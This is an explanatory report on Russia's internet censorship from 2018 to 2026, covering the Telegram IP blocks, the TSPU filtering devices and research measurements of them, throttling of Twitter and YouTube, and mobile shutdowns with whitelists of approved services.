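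Roskomnadzor started on Monday 16 April by blocking about 9,000 addresses that belonged to Telegram, its head, Alexander Zharov, said in an interview reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Regulator Blocks Over 2M Amazon, Google IP Addresses After Telegram Ban* (2018). Telegram had prepared by renting servers from Amazon and Google. Each time a user connected, the app received a new address on one of their cloud platforms, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018). A cloud customer can change addresses quickly and cheaply, but Roskomnadzor had to find each new address and add it to the list, and then thousands of providers had to load the update.

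So Roskomnadzor stopped blocking single addresses and began blocking the ranges around them. It then blocked some 600,000 addresses linked to Amazon. By early Tuesday the total had passed 2.5 million, and it soon reached almost 16 million, as Meduza's *Russia’s federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018) reported. Most of these addresses came from 18 Google and Amazon networks. The security company Qrator Labs, cited in Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018), put the networks' combined size at more than 15 million addresses, or over 800,000 each on average. Later counts that month ranged from almost 18 million to nearly 20 million.

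Hardly any of these addresses were connected to Telegram. Evdokimov found that the app was using 18 of the three million Amazon addresses on the list, or about one in 170,000.

### Everything else breaks

The rest belonged or were available to anyone who rented computing from the same companies. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of services that failed in the following days. Google's reCAPTCHA, which many sites use to tell people from spam programs, stopped working for many Russians. The national association of motor insurers depended on it, and on 23 April its online policy sales fell to a quarter of their usual number. Some dental scanners would not start because they could not check their licences with a cloud server. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), Tanya Lokshina writes from Moscow that she could not open Amazon, Google Search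 or her airline's check-in page over one weekend.

Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks were to blame, and Meduza could not confirm the cause of each failure. One supermarket chain, for instance, blamed its data provider after its checkouts stopped for half a day. But the complaints strongly suggest that blocking the cloud services caused the failures. By 25 April a hotline run by ROCIT, a Russian civil society organisation, had received 3,439 complaints, 70 percent of them about Google's services and 17 percent about Amazon's. Roskomnadzor's own hotline received more than 46,000. One property company sued over losses it estimated at five million roubles in ten days, and about 150 organisations filed complaints against the regulator.

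Telegram, meanwhile, mostly kept working, and many people could use it without a VPN or proxy. Providers were part of the reason. Ermoshina and Musiani followed their online discussions during the ban and found that many refused to block the app or only pretended to. A company that sold filtering equipment offered providers a package that kept popular sites open for customers while making them appear blocked to Roskomnadzor's inspection device.

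The cloud companies did not help either. Roskomnadzor's deputy head, V. A. Subbotin, complained that Amazon and Google knew exactly which addresses Telegram was using and could have separated them from the rest. He was probably right, which makes Telegram's success less impressive. The app survived because these two American companies kept renting it servers, and either could have stopped. Roskomnadzor had much less power over them than over a Russian provider. Its talks with Amazon had produced nothing by 26 April, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018), and the agency suggested that the reasons might be political.

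### The retreat

Roskomnadzor gradually removed most of the addresses from its list. *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) reports that about 650,000 were left when it lifted the ban on 18 June 2020, and that the number soon fell to just over 30,000. According to Durov, Telegram's Russian audience had doubled during the ban, to about 30 million. The app might have grown faster without the ban, but it is hard to argue that the block had worked. Zharov, the president's spokesman and several ministries had stayed on Telegram, and the state used it to inform the public about the coronavirus epidemic despite the ban.

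The communications ministry said the ban was lifted because Telegram had agreed to remove channels involved in terrorism and drug sales, and because of the "technical impossibility" of blocking it. Pigman adds a political reason. Members of parliament had just introduced a bill to end the ban, and Roskomnadzor may have preferred to lift the ban before parliament could force it to.

Russia could have kept 18 million addresses blocked and told businesses to find other suppliers, so "impossibility" is too strong a word. It chose not to because shops, insurers and airlines relied on the same cloud services as Telegram. ROCIT's director said businesses found that Russian equivalents were either much worse or did not exist. China had avoided much of this problem by blocking Google and other foreign services early, while domestic companies grew to replace them.

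Officials concluded that they should not block by address when the target shared its address, or could swap it, with companies the economy depended on. They also decided not to leave blocking to providers, who paid for the equipment, answered to angry customers and had good reason to cheat. CEPA's *Putin Wakes Up to the Danger of a Free Internet* lists the decentralised network and Russians' preference for global apps among the obstacles the censors identified. Under a law passed in 2019, while the ban was still in force, Roskomnadzor began putting its own filters on providers' networks. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026) explains that these filters can recognise a messaging app by its traffic pattern, whatever address it uses.

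## Russia installs state-run filters and prepares for disconnection, 2019 to 2024

President Vladimir Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law on 1 May 2019, and most of it took effect that November. Its stated purpose was to keep the internet running inside Russia if a foreign power attacked it or cut it off. *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"* (Epifanova, 2020) reports that the bill's explanatory note cited the American cyber strategy of September 2018, which accused Russia of cyberattacks and promised to punish those responsible. In practice, Russia has used the law mainly for censorship.

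### What the law requires

The law has four main parts, which make very different technical demands. The best known requires every provider to install filtering equipment, called TSPU from the Russian for "technical means of countering threats". The state supplies the equipment free, and Roskomnadzor controls it remotely. The devices must be fast enough to handle each provider's traffic, and Roskomnadzor needs a way to send the same instructions to all of them.

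Another part of the law lets Roskomnadzor take over traffic routing in an emergency, which a draft decree defined broadly enough to include equipment failures and hacking. Roskomnadzor can then order the operator of any autonomous system to change its routes, keep domestic traffic off foreign networks, and send traffic through exchange points that the agency monitors. Each operator would have to reconfigure its own routers. Epifanova counted more than 40 providers on Russia's borders and no large chokepoints. The law also requires the owners of cross-border lines to tell Roskomnadzor what each line is for and what equipment is on it, because without such a register nobody could be sure of having closed every line.

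The law also created a national DNS, due to start in January 2021. The Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* (2023) describes it as a copy of the global DNS, although Epifanova had expected a separate and possibly incompatible system. If Russia lost contact with the DNS servers abroad, resolvers that used the copy could still find Russian sites. But whoever keeps the copy can delete names from it. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that at least 13 sites, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from the national DNS in February 2026. Users whose resolvers rely on it now get a response that these sites do not exist.

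The law's main provisions also require network operators to take part in regular exercises (CircleID, 2019). By the end of 2024, only the filters had clearly worked across the country.

### Inside a provider's network

If the phone in Moscow now requests a banned site in Frankfurt, its packets reach a TSPU device within the first few routers. Roskomnadzor advises providers to install the device before the equipment that makes many customers share one public address, so that it can still distinguish each customer's traffic.

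The device sits directly in the path of the traffic and tracks which side started each connection, because it blocks by name only connections started inside Russia. It checks the server name in the phone's opening message against its blocklist. If the name is not listed, the packets continue. If it is, the device usually lets the message go on to Frankfurt, then removes the contents of the server's reply and turns it into a reset.

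Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, found that for some domain names the device lets five to eight more packets through and then discards everything in both directions. It can also discard all packets sent to a listed address, or slow a connection by discarding packets above a set rate.

Roskomnadzor decides what to block, and its technical arm, the General Radio Frequency Centre, runs the equipment. *Access Denied* (2026), a report from the Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), which is associated with the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, describes the arrangement using operators' accounts and leaked documents. A contractor asks the internet provider for a map of its network and installs the equipment on the lines that connect it to other networks. The provider supplies space, electricity and remote access. It cannot switch the device off, and it is liable for any traffic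 that bypasses the device. A provider with traffic of up to 10 gigabits a second can avoid hosting a device by sending its traffic through a larger operator that has one.

The foundation opposes the government, but academic measurements support its account of where the devices are. The measurements also show that small providers in the Siberian city of Tyumen rely on equipment inside Rostelecom, the large state-controlled carrier.

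Estimates of the cost differ widely. In the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019), computer scientist Roya Ensafi put the equipment at a few thousand dollars per device. ACF cites a contract phase worth 4.3 billion roubles in 2020 and planned spending of 24.7 billion roubles for 2022 to 2024, or about $270 million at late-2024 exchange rates. ACF's figures include servers and running costs, but the system still seems to have cost more than Ensafi expected.

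Russia also depended on foreign technology to build the filtering system. It imported most of the original equipment, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship* (2024), and ACF lists servers from the Chinese company Huawei. In June 2024 an official at the Radio Frequency Centre said Russian products could now meet the system's requirements.

### Slowing Twitter, March 2021

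Roskomnadzor first used the filters openly on 10 March 2021. It announced that it was slowing Twitter on all mobile connections and half of landline ones because the company had not removed posts the agency considered illegal. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues began testing within hours (*Throttling Twitter*, 2021).

They used eight connections in Russia, four mobile and four landline, and seven were affected. They recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter on the unaffected connection, then replayed the recording between the seven affected connections and a server at their university. Although no packets went to Twitter, the speed fell to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, slow enough that the image would take at least 20 seconds to load. The slowdown disappeared when they replayed the recording with every bit flipped, so the filter was reacting to something in the contents.

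To find out what triggered the slowdown, the group scrambled everything except the opening message, and the connection was still slow. Scrambling the parts of that message that mark the server name field restored normal speed. By 19 May, a public website that let Russians compare Twitter's speed with another site's had recorded 34,016 slow results from 401 autonomous systems.

The first version of the rule also slowed unrelated sites such as microsoft.com and reddit.com, because it applied to any domain name containing "t.co", the domain Twitter uses to shorten links. Roskomnadzor corrected this rule within about a day, but another rule slowed any name ending in "twitter.com", such as throttletwitter.com, until early April. The filters also slowed a domain that supplied scripts Twitter needed to work, although the agency said it was slowing only pictures, audio and video.

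Many Russian government websites went down on the same day. Global Voices (2021) reports that commentators suspected the new filters, while officials blamed a technical fault at Rostelecom. Access Now's *Russia throttled Twitter* reports that Rostelecom attributed the outage to one of its data centres. The cause remains uncertain. The faulty rule does not explain the outage, since names ending in gov.ru do not contain "t.co", but another fault in the equipment might.

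The filters caused trouble for at least one provider. After suffering outages, OBIT took the TSPU devices out of the path to restore its service, which stopped the slowdown on its network for about two days from 19 March. A device that all traffic must pass through can block more reliably than one that reads a copy of the traffic, but it can also take down the network if it fails.

Twitter eventually removed 91 percent of the material Roskomnadzor listed, and on 17 May the agency ended the slowdown on landlines. Xue and colleagues consider this proof that throttling works as a means of pressure. Throttling probably helped, but Roskomnadzor had also threatened to block Twitter completely by 15 May, and a Russian fine of 8.9 million roubles added to the pressure.

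### Finding the filters from abroad

The Twitter study showed that providers across Russia were acting alike, but could not show how many had the equipment. The 2022 TSPU study aimed to count the equipment. The researchers had one home connection each in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk, all with different providers. They first identified behaviour that was the same on all three connections and so likely to come from centrally run equipment.

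The researchers could detect TSPU devices by how they handle fragmented packets. Computers can send a packet in fragments, and a TSPU device holds the fragments until the last one arrives. If there are more than 45, it discards them all. Most other equipment has a different limit, such as 64 for the Linux operating system. The researchers could send a machine in Russia a harmless packet from abroad in 45 fragments, and then another in 46. If the machine responded only to the first, there was probably a TSPU device in front of it. In a comparison sample of a million American machines, only 0.7 percent responded this way.

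In April 2022, researchers tested 4,005,138 combinations of address and port in 4,986 Russian autonomous systems. About a quarter of the combinations, 1,013,600, appeared to be behind a TSPU device. They were in only 650 autonomous systems, 13 percent of those tested, but the devices were much more common in large networks. Of the 85 networks with at least 5,000 tested combinations, more than three-quarters had some behind a device.

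True coverage was probably much higher, because the test could not detect devices that received only outgoing traffic or those installed behind the address-sharing equipment, where Roskomnadzor recommended putting them. According to Roskomnadzor statements that ACF cites, every connection point at the major providers had TSPU by August 2023.

The group could also locate the devices. Each fragment carries a counter that limits how many routers it can cross, and TSPU resets the counter on later fragments to match the first. The researchers gave the second fragment a low counter and raised it step by step until the fragment reached the device, which then forwarded it with the first fragment's higher counter. In about 70 percent of cases, the device was no more than two routers from the destination.

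Blocking was also reliable. The researchers sent 20,000 requests from three home connections for each type of blocking they could test. On two of the connections, fewer than 0.3 percent got through. On the third, up to 2.2 percent did, apparently because traffic there passed through one device instead of two. These failure rates compare well with Batke and Edelson's estimate for China, although the tests were different.

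In 2022, Russia's filters could not reassemble a message that the sender had split across several packets, which China's filter had been able to do since at least 2013. Anyone whose software split the opening message could get past Russia's filters. Xue and colleagues suspect that Russia had chosen cheap devices in many places over powerful ones in a few.

### Central command in place of gateways

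The same study shows that blocking became more complete and more uniform when the state took it over from the providers. The study tested 10,000 domains that Roskomnadzor had added to the national blocklist since January 2022. TSPU blocked the same 9,655 on all three home connections, while Rostelecom's own DNS filter blocked only 1,302 and OBIT's blocked 3,943.

TSPU also blocked names not on the official list, including Google Play, Google News and the VPN company NordVPN. Roskomnadzor no longer had to publish an entry for providers to act on, so outsiders could no longer use leaked copies of the list to learn what it was blocking.

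Data from Psiphon, a tool for getting around filters, suggest how quickly a central order could take effect. Psiphon tries several methods of connecting and settles on one that works. On 16 March 2022, the share of its Russian connections using fast, direct methods that are fairly easy to block fell from 99 percent to between 10 and 20 percent within an hour. The change started at 15:16 UTC on Rostelecom and other large landline networks, and reached mobile carriers about ten minutes later. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, think this may have been a central change to TSPU. Thousands of providers updating their own filters would be unlikely to act so close together.

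Russia thus achieved much of what China does at its gateways without rebuilding its network, but the two systems differ in important ways.

| | China's national filter | Russia's TSPU |
|---|---|---|
| Location | State carriers' border and backbone networks | Private and state providers' networks, mostly near users |
| Position | Usually reads a copy of the traffic | In the path of the traffic |
| Traffic inside the country | Mostly out of its reach | Within its reach |
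| Burden on the state | A few powerful sites | Thousands of devices to maintain |

Control of domestic traffic may be the most important difference. In the 2021 tests, a connection between two Russian machines slowed down if it carried a Twitter domain name, even though it never left the country. Moving a banned service to a server inside Russia would therefore not get it past the filter. The devices can also enforce different rules in different regions. Roskomnadzor later needed this ability when it practised cutting off part of the country.

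### Closing the border from both sides, 2022

Russia slowed Twitter again on 26 February 2022, two days after it invaded Ukraine. It limited the site to 600 to 700 bytes per second, about 25 times slower than in 2021, which made it effectively unusable. Volunteers' tests in OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) show that Russia had blocked Twitter and Facebook outright by 4 March. It also blocked news outlets that month, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and Meduza.

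People outside Russia were losing access to Russian sites at the same time. In May 2022, Ramesh and colleagues tested 623 government domains from four connections in Russia and 15 in other countries. Of the 542 that worked from Russia, 136 refused every foreign connection and another 112 opened abroad only from Kazakhstan, a combined 46 percent. Historical scans suggest that most of this blocking began after the invasion. All 99 sites that failed to respond anywhere abroad had disappeared from one series of scans between 27 February and 20 March.

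Russia was defending the sites against floods of traffic. On 26 February a Ukrainian official called on volunteer hackers to attack Russian targets, and the same day Rostelecom stopped announcing routes to the government's main services website. But the agencies used many different methods, and people in some countries could reach some sites but not others. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that Russia was unprepared. This counts against the law's official purpose, which was to protect against foreign attack through central management.

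Many foreign organisations were also blocking Russian users. The researchers tested 8,763 popular sites and traced each failed connection to see whether it failed inside Russia or near the foreign server. Sixty-eight sites had DNS servers that did not answer Russian queries, 90 did not accept connections, and 286 returned a refusal. The paper's total of 444 seems to double-count 29 sites that used both of the first two methods. The sites blocking Russians included American local newspapers, 11 North American universities, Netflix and Spotify.

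On all four Russian connections, Russia was blocking only 87 sites on the same list by name. So more foreign sites were refusing Russian visitors than Russia was blocking. These counts are a poor measure of relative harm, since far more people used Facebook than any university's home page. There was also no comparable test from before the war, and some sites may have refused Russian visitors for years.

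The companies that issue website certificates had a wider effect when several stopped serving Russian domains and DigiCert revoked certificates it had issued to Russian banks. Browsers warn users away from a site without a valid certificate, so the Russian government set up its own issuer, which most foreign browsers don't trust. Ramesh and colleagues checked 3,722 domains on the issuer's published list and found only 114 using its certificates in the Russian browser Yandex. Even these few sites gave people a reason to install a state certificate, which interception equipment like Geedge's needs to read encrypted traffic.

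Two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, announced in March 2022 that they would stop serving Russian customers. Russia stayed connected because its networks had many other foreign links. This lack of chokepoints had also made the country's internet hard to censor.

On 28 March 2022, while trying to block Twitter, the Russian provider RTComm repeated Pakistan's mistake of 2008. For 45 minutes it announced a range of Twitter's addresses to the world as its own. This time Twitter had certified its routes, so networks that checked the certification rejected the false one.

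### Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off

Ukraine's government wanted to go much further than the carriers. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote to ICANN's head, Göran Marby, asking ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke their sites' certificates, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He added that he would ask RIPE NCC to take back Russian networks' addresses.

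Marby (2022) refused the request on 2 March, replying that ICANN was an independent technical organisation. He wrote of the internet that "no one actor has the ability to control it or shut it down" (quoted in Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet*). Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* argues that Ukraine overestimated ICANN's powers. ICANN does not issue website certificates, for example.

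ICANN could have switched off the root servers Fedorov listed, because they were copies of the one it runs itself, but Russian resolvers would then have sent their queries to other copies. Removing .ru from the list of top-level domains would have done more damage, because people abroad would gradually have become unable to find .ru sites. Inside Russia, however, the national DNS could have kept .ru working. The request matched almost exactly the foreign threat that Russia had used to justify its law, but ICANN refused, so the national DNS was never tested in this way.

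### Slowing YouTube, 2024

Russia left YouTube open when it blocked other sites in 2022. In March 2024 YouTube had 96 million monthly users in Russia, more than VKontakte, the country's largest social network, according to *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a report from OSW, a Polish government research institute. YouTube's audience grew during events that state television was likely to play down, such as the death of Navalny and Ukraine's advance into the Russian region of Kursk.

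OSW dates the slowdown of YouTube to September 2024 on computers and televisions, and to December on mobile devices. Officials said YouTube was breaking Russian law and demanded that it lift its restrictions on state channels. By February 2025 YouTube traffic had fallen by 80 percent, but its monthly users had only dropped to somewhat below 90 million, while VKontakte's had risen to 92 million.

The two YouTube figures are consistent if most people still opened the site occasionally but watched much less. Some of the lost traffic may also have moved to VPNs. These are audience figures, so they don't show how the filters slowed the site or how much of the decline the filters caused.

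Russia never formally banned YouTube during this period. OSW thinks the government feared a public backlash and hoped that frustrated viewers would move to Russian services. This resembles the friction that Margaret Roberts described in China. Throttling also makes censorship harder to recognise, because a slow video could be caused by the site, the provider or the user's equipment. It was less successful at putting pressure on Google. Twitter had given in to most of Roskomnadzor's demands in 2021, but Google complied with only a small fraction of the 784,000 removals Russia requested in 2024.

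### Three regions lose the foreign internet, December 2024

Russia can slow a single service with a rule about its name, but disconnecting from the global internet requires finding every domestic service that depends on something abroad. The law calls for at least one exercise a year, but Meduza's *Russia's federal censorship agency plans routine tests disconnecting the Russian internet* (2024) lists only three before December 2024, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Officials called the 2019 exercise a success but gave few technical details. Experts cited in The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) considered the earlier trials unsuccessful and said they had ended sooner than planned.

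In November 2024 Russia's central bank told the companies it worked with, in a letter, that another exercise was coming in unnamed regions. One aim, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *In russia training on disconnection from global internet planned for December* (2024), was to identify systems that depended on resources outside Russia. Roskomnadzor said the exercises were routine and did not affect ordinary users.

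On 6 December, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia, three mainly Muslim regions in the North Caucasus, lost access to much of the foreign internet. Ellco, an internet provider in Dagestan, told its customers that Roskomnadzor's exercise had restricted access from 16:00, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor disconnected part of Russia from the foreign Internet in test mode* (2024). NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, measured a disruption of nearly 24 hours in Dagestan. YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram stopped working. VPNs didn't restore access, which suggests that the filters were discarding most foreign traffic rather than checking it against a list of banned sites, though they may have blocked VPNs separately.

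Some services of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, also failed. UNN's *Roskomnadzor's exercises led to blocking of foreign services in the South Caucasus* (2024) also mentions trouble with Russian sites. None of these reports identifies the cause. A Russian service can fail because it loads a script from abroad, checks a certificate with a foreign company or keeps some data on a foreign server. It can also fail because a filter wrongly treats its addresses as foreign. In either case, the exercise exposed the sort of weakness the central bank's letter described.

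Roskomnadzor was wrong that ordinary users would notice nothing. Its stated goal was to check that important Russian and foreign services would keep working if someone abroad interfered, and several of the most popular ones did not. The exercise was more convincing as a test of the state's ability to cut off a region. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks that was the real purpose, since all three regions had seen recent unrest. Cutting off three regions for a day is still much easier than cutting off the whole country for a month, when stored data would go out of date and banks, factories and airlines would all have to replace foreign systems at once.

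Over the same weekend, the authorities warned that they might restrict eight foreign hosting companies. One was Amazon Web Services. Roskomnadzor had blocked millions of its addresses in 2018 and then had to unblock them.

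## Russia cuts mobile internet and admits only approved sites, 2025 to 2026

In December 2024 Russia cut three regions off from most of the foreign internet for about a day. From mid-2025 the authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet across cities and whole regions, which blocked access to Russian sites as well as foreign ones. In September 2025 they began exempting a short list of Russian services from the shutdowns. By July 2026 about half of all mobile sessions in and around Moscow could reach only the services on that list.

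### Banned sites and approved sites

Until 2025 Russia's filters let everything through except what Roskomnadzor had banned. This kind of filtering requires the censor to recognise the traffic he wants to block, and VPN developers try to disguise theirs. Zair-Bek (2026), in *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, argues that Roskomnadzor was losing this contest. Newer VPNs imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic, and blocking all encrypted traffic would stop banks and shops from working.

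A filter with an approved list, often called a whitelist, only has to recognise what it lets through, and it discards everything else without examining it further. It blocks a VPN connection to an unapproved server in Frankfurt, however well the software disguises the traffic. If it fails to recognise a lawful site, it blocks that site, whereas a filter with a blocklist lets through any banned site it fails to recognise.

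China did something similar in Xinjiang in 2009, when it left people little beyond official regional sites. Russia's approved list is longer, but in November 2026 it had only about 900 entries and excluded nearly all of the web. Russia's 2019 blocklist, by contrast, left most of the web open, although it named more than 130,000 domains.

### How the list works on a phone

A phone's traffic passes through a nearby base station and the mobile operator's equipment, so the operator can restrict one district without affecting its neighbors. A full shutdown cuts off all mobile internet, while whitelist mode lets phones reach only approved services. Voice calls usually still work, and so does Wi-Fi, because it relies on a landline.

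*Бань-ка по белому*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, describes the list as a set of services and IP addresses that remain accessible when mobile internet is off. The Digital Development Ministry approves the list. To qualify, a service must keep its servers in Russia and must not let users hide their addresses or set up a proxy. The last condition is essential because a listed service that relayed traffic elsewhere would let its users reach the whole internet.

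A filter that admits an approved shop's address also admits any other sites that share it. Shared addresses caused the opposite problem in the 2018 attempt to block Telegram, when blocking an address also blocked the other sites that used it. In August 2026 the ministry told hosting, content-delivery and web-protection companies to move approved services into separate blocks of addresses, a plan that the FSB had already endorsed, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry was also pursuing approved sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs.

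Filtering by name instead of address would leave another gap. *The Second War with Telegram*, an April 2026 analysis from Re: Russia, explains that some VPNs put an approved name, such as browser.yandex.com, in the server name field while connecting to a different server. A filter that read only the name would let this traffic through. The sender can't fake the destination address in the same way, because the packets would go to the wrong machine. This is probably why the ministry wanted approved services to have their own address blocks.

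### From 57 services to 900

The ministry's first list, published in September 2025, had 57 sites, Mediazona reports. They included the state services portal Gosuslugi, the news agency RIA Novosti, the social network VKontakte, Yandex, large banks and the main online marketplaces. By April 2026 the ministry counted more than 500 sites. Sobaka.ru, a St Petersburg magazine, lists a propagandist's channel, a hockey league and a volunteer rescue group among the additions that spring.

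On 12 November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the list of approved services had reached 900 and was close to its limit. He attributed the limit to unspecified technical constraints on mobile operators. The number of addresses probably does not fully explain it, since Russian providers loaded rules covering almost 18 million addresses in 2018. Keeping each entry complete may be harder, because an app often needs several other servers for logging in, maps or payments, and it fails if the operator has missed one of them.

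Even important approved services fail. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites a late July test by the technology site CNews in which Sberbank, the country's largest bank, did not load on any of the four big operators' networks. Aris also found no single public register of approved sites. The ministry had released several partial lists, and what a customer could open varied by operator and region.

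The list kept growing after Shadayev's warning. From 19 November it covered the agricultural inspectorate's information systems, including a portal for beekeepers, according to Vedomosti's *Информсистемы Россельхознадзора включили в «белые списки»* (2026). On 30 November the state agricultural bank announced that it had joined. Interfax's *РСХБ включен в "белый список" сервисов* reports that the head of the central bank had wanted every bank on the list, but said that technical limits ruled out adding them all at once and that the large ones would go first.

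The state can use a place on the list as a reward. Shadayev said the FSB had a decisive say in who gets one. In early 2026 the FSB demanded that several major banks install SORM, the interception equipment that internet providers already had to use, and banks that refused stayed off the list. A shop or bank that customers can't reach during a shutdown loses business to competitors on the list, so few companies can afford to refuse.

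### From the border regions to central Moscow

Moscow had a mobile internet shutdown before the Victory Day parade in May 2025, and shutdowns became widespread in June. A woman in Rostov-on-Don, in the south, told Mediazona that cuts were starting at four in the afternoon instead of seven or eight in the evening. Taxi drivers there gathered near open Wi-Fi. A teenager in Bryansk, on the Ukrainian border, said there was almost no connection by September and that most shops had stopped accepting cards.

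In February 2026 the lower house of parliament approved a bill that allows the FSB to make operators shut down mobile communications. Between readings, members changed the FSB's "requests" to "demands" and removed the requirement of a security threat. The only rules for using this power are those the president sets by decree.

The following month, mobile internet in central Moscow was out for nearly three weeks. The Russian business publication The Bell, cited by Mediazona, reported that the FSB's research and technical department had given operators lists of individual base stations to disable. For part of the outage, Gosuslugi, the railways' site and VKontakte's services still worked, with some problems. Zair-Bek calls this the first large-scale use of the approved list in Moscow.

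By autumn the ministry was announcing some restrictions in advance. Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026) reports daytime limits inside the Third Ring Road during two international summits, with approved sites exempt.

The best data on how often people encountered these restrictions come from Vigo, which makes network-monitoring software. It analysed about a billion mobile sessions and reported the share that were unrestricted.

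| Area | Period in 2026 | Unrestricted sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish Autonomous Region, in the Far East | June | 75.7% |
| Tuva, in Siberia | June | 72.3% |
| Leningrad region | July | 58.9% |
| Moscow and Moscow region | July | about 49% |
| St Petersburg | July | 43.9% |
| Central Federal District, average | July | 30.5% |
| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, on the border | 31 July | about 12% |

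Kommersant's headline and opening lines apply such figures to the first half of the year or to seven months, but the data in the article describe single months or a single day. The 30.5 percent figure for the Central Federal District is probably an average that counts each region equally, because more than half the district's people live in or around Moscow, where about half of sessions were unrestricted. The unrestricted share of all sessions in the district was probably higher.

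In Bryansk, the share of unrestricted sessions fell by 70.6 percentage points in six months, while in Moscow it rose by 4.7. Even in the least restricted region, about a quarter of sessions were limited to approved sites.

The VPN company Amnezia counts shutdowns by a different method. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia's monitoring project recorded 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Amnezia sells a way round Russian blocking and so benefits from alarm about it, but its count is consistent with Vigo's account. The project had also begun to detect simultaneous shutdowns at several operators or in neighbouring regions, which suggests that they came from the same order. One man in the Vologda region told Pedler that he was changing the name of his Wi-Fi network to pass messages to his mother.

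### Drones as a reason

Officials say the shutdowns protect against Ukrainian drones. A drone that carries a SIM card can use the mobile network to send back video or receive instructions, and a mobile operator cannot easily tell it from a phone. The approved list lets everyone else keep using some sites during a shutdown. The head of the operator VimpelCom, who according to The Bell first proposed the list, has since suggested giving full access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as human.

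Some evidence supports the official explanation. Vigo found the heaviest restrictions on the Ukrainian border and the lightest in Siberia and the Far East. In a lawsuit by 24 Volgograd residents, the FSB cited a restricted government decree of 11 September 2025 on cutting mobile service during drone threats (UA.News, *FSB Federacji Rosyjskiej potwierdziła istnienie rozporządzenia rządu dotyczącego odcięcia dostępu do internetu*). Operators who carry out such orders must keep their cooperation secret. The court held its first hearing in the case on 17 November 2026.

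But drones kept striking southern Russia during the shutdowns. Mediazona adds that the army was growing frustrated at the prospect of losing communications. It also cites shutdowns far from the front, in Omsk, Tyumen and Arkhangelsk, though these are weaker evidence against the official reason because Ukraine has long-range drones. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* argues that security is largely a pretext for keeping Russians from independent news and from organising protests. The removal of the security condition from the FSB bill is stronger evidence than the location of the shutdowns, because a law meant only for drone attacks would not have needed that change.

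Drone defence is probably the reason for many of the mobile internet shutdowns in the border regions. It explains the three-week shutdown in Moscow less well, since officials gave no end date and one government source told The Bell only that the purpose was "countering threats". It does not explain why Russia also restricted messaging apps on landline connections.

### WhatsApp, Telegram and Max

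Roskomnadzor began blocking voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, officially to prevent telephone fraud. By October it had completely restricted both apps in parts of the south, and by late November it was slowing WhatsApp nationwide. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, accused the government of trying to take private communication away from more than 100 million people.

Telegram was politically harder to block. Its average daily reach grew from 23 percent of Russians over 11 before the 2022 blocks to 65 percent in February 2026, mainly because readers and media moved there from Facebook, Instagram and blocked news sites. On 10 February Roskomnadzor said it was tightening restrictions on Telegram, and it later announced a complete block for early April. By late March only about one in four attempts to use the app or its website succeeded, according to a monitoring project that Re: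 Russia cites.

Changing IP addresses, which had kept Telegram working in 2018, no longer helped much against the new filters. Many people turned to VPNs instead. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, claimed on 4 April that 65 million Russians were using the app through a VPN, a figure Re: Russia considers somewhat too high.

The block also hurt the state, since Telegram was important to Russian soldiers, officials and businesses. The opposition's readers had more practice with VPNs, and by *Novaya Gazeta*'s count, opposition channels lost only 17 percent of their views in the second half of March, while pro-government channels lost 40 percent.

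The government's replacement is Max, a messaging app modelled on China's WeChat and built on the platform of VK, the company that runs VKontakte. President Putin ordered its creation in June 2025. Parliament then required managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to use it to communicate with residents, and schools and universities threatened students who refused to install it. By April 2026, half the population used it on an average day.

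Max has a large audience, but not everyone trusts it. The news outlet Faridaily reported that officials were buying separate phones just for Max, and military units in Ukraine received orders not to use it. In March a technical analysis on the Russian forum Habr showed that the Android app checked whether Telegram, WhatsApp and other services were reachable. The app sent the results to Max's servers, along with the user's real IP address and whether a VPN was on. Max's press service said the app needed the address for calls, but its calling technology does not require the app to look it up.

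China had its own apps in place early, whereas Russia tried to move tens of millions of people off Telegram when they already had their contacts, news and customers there. This gave them a strong reason to look for a way around the filter.

### How many Russians use VPNs

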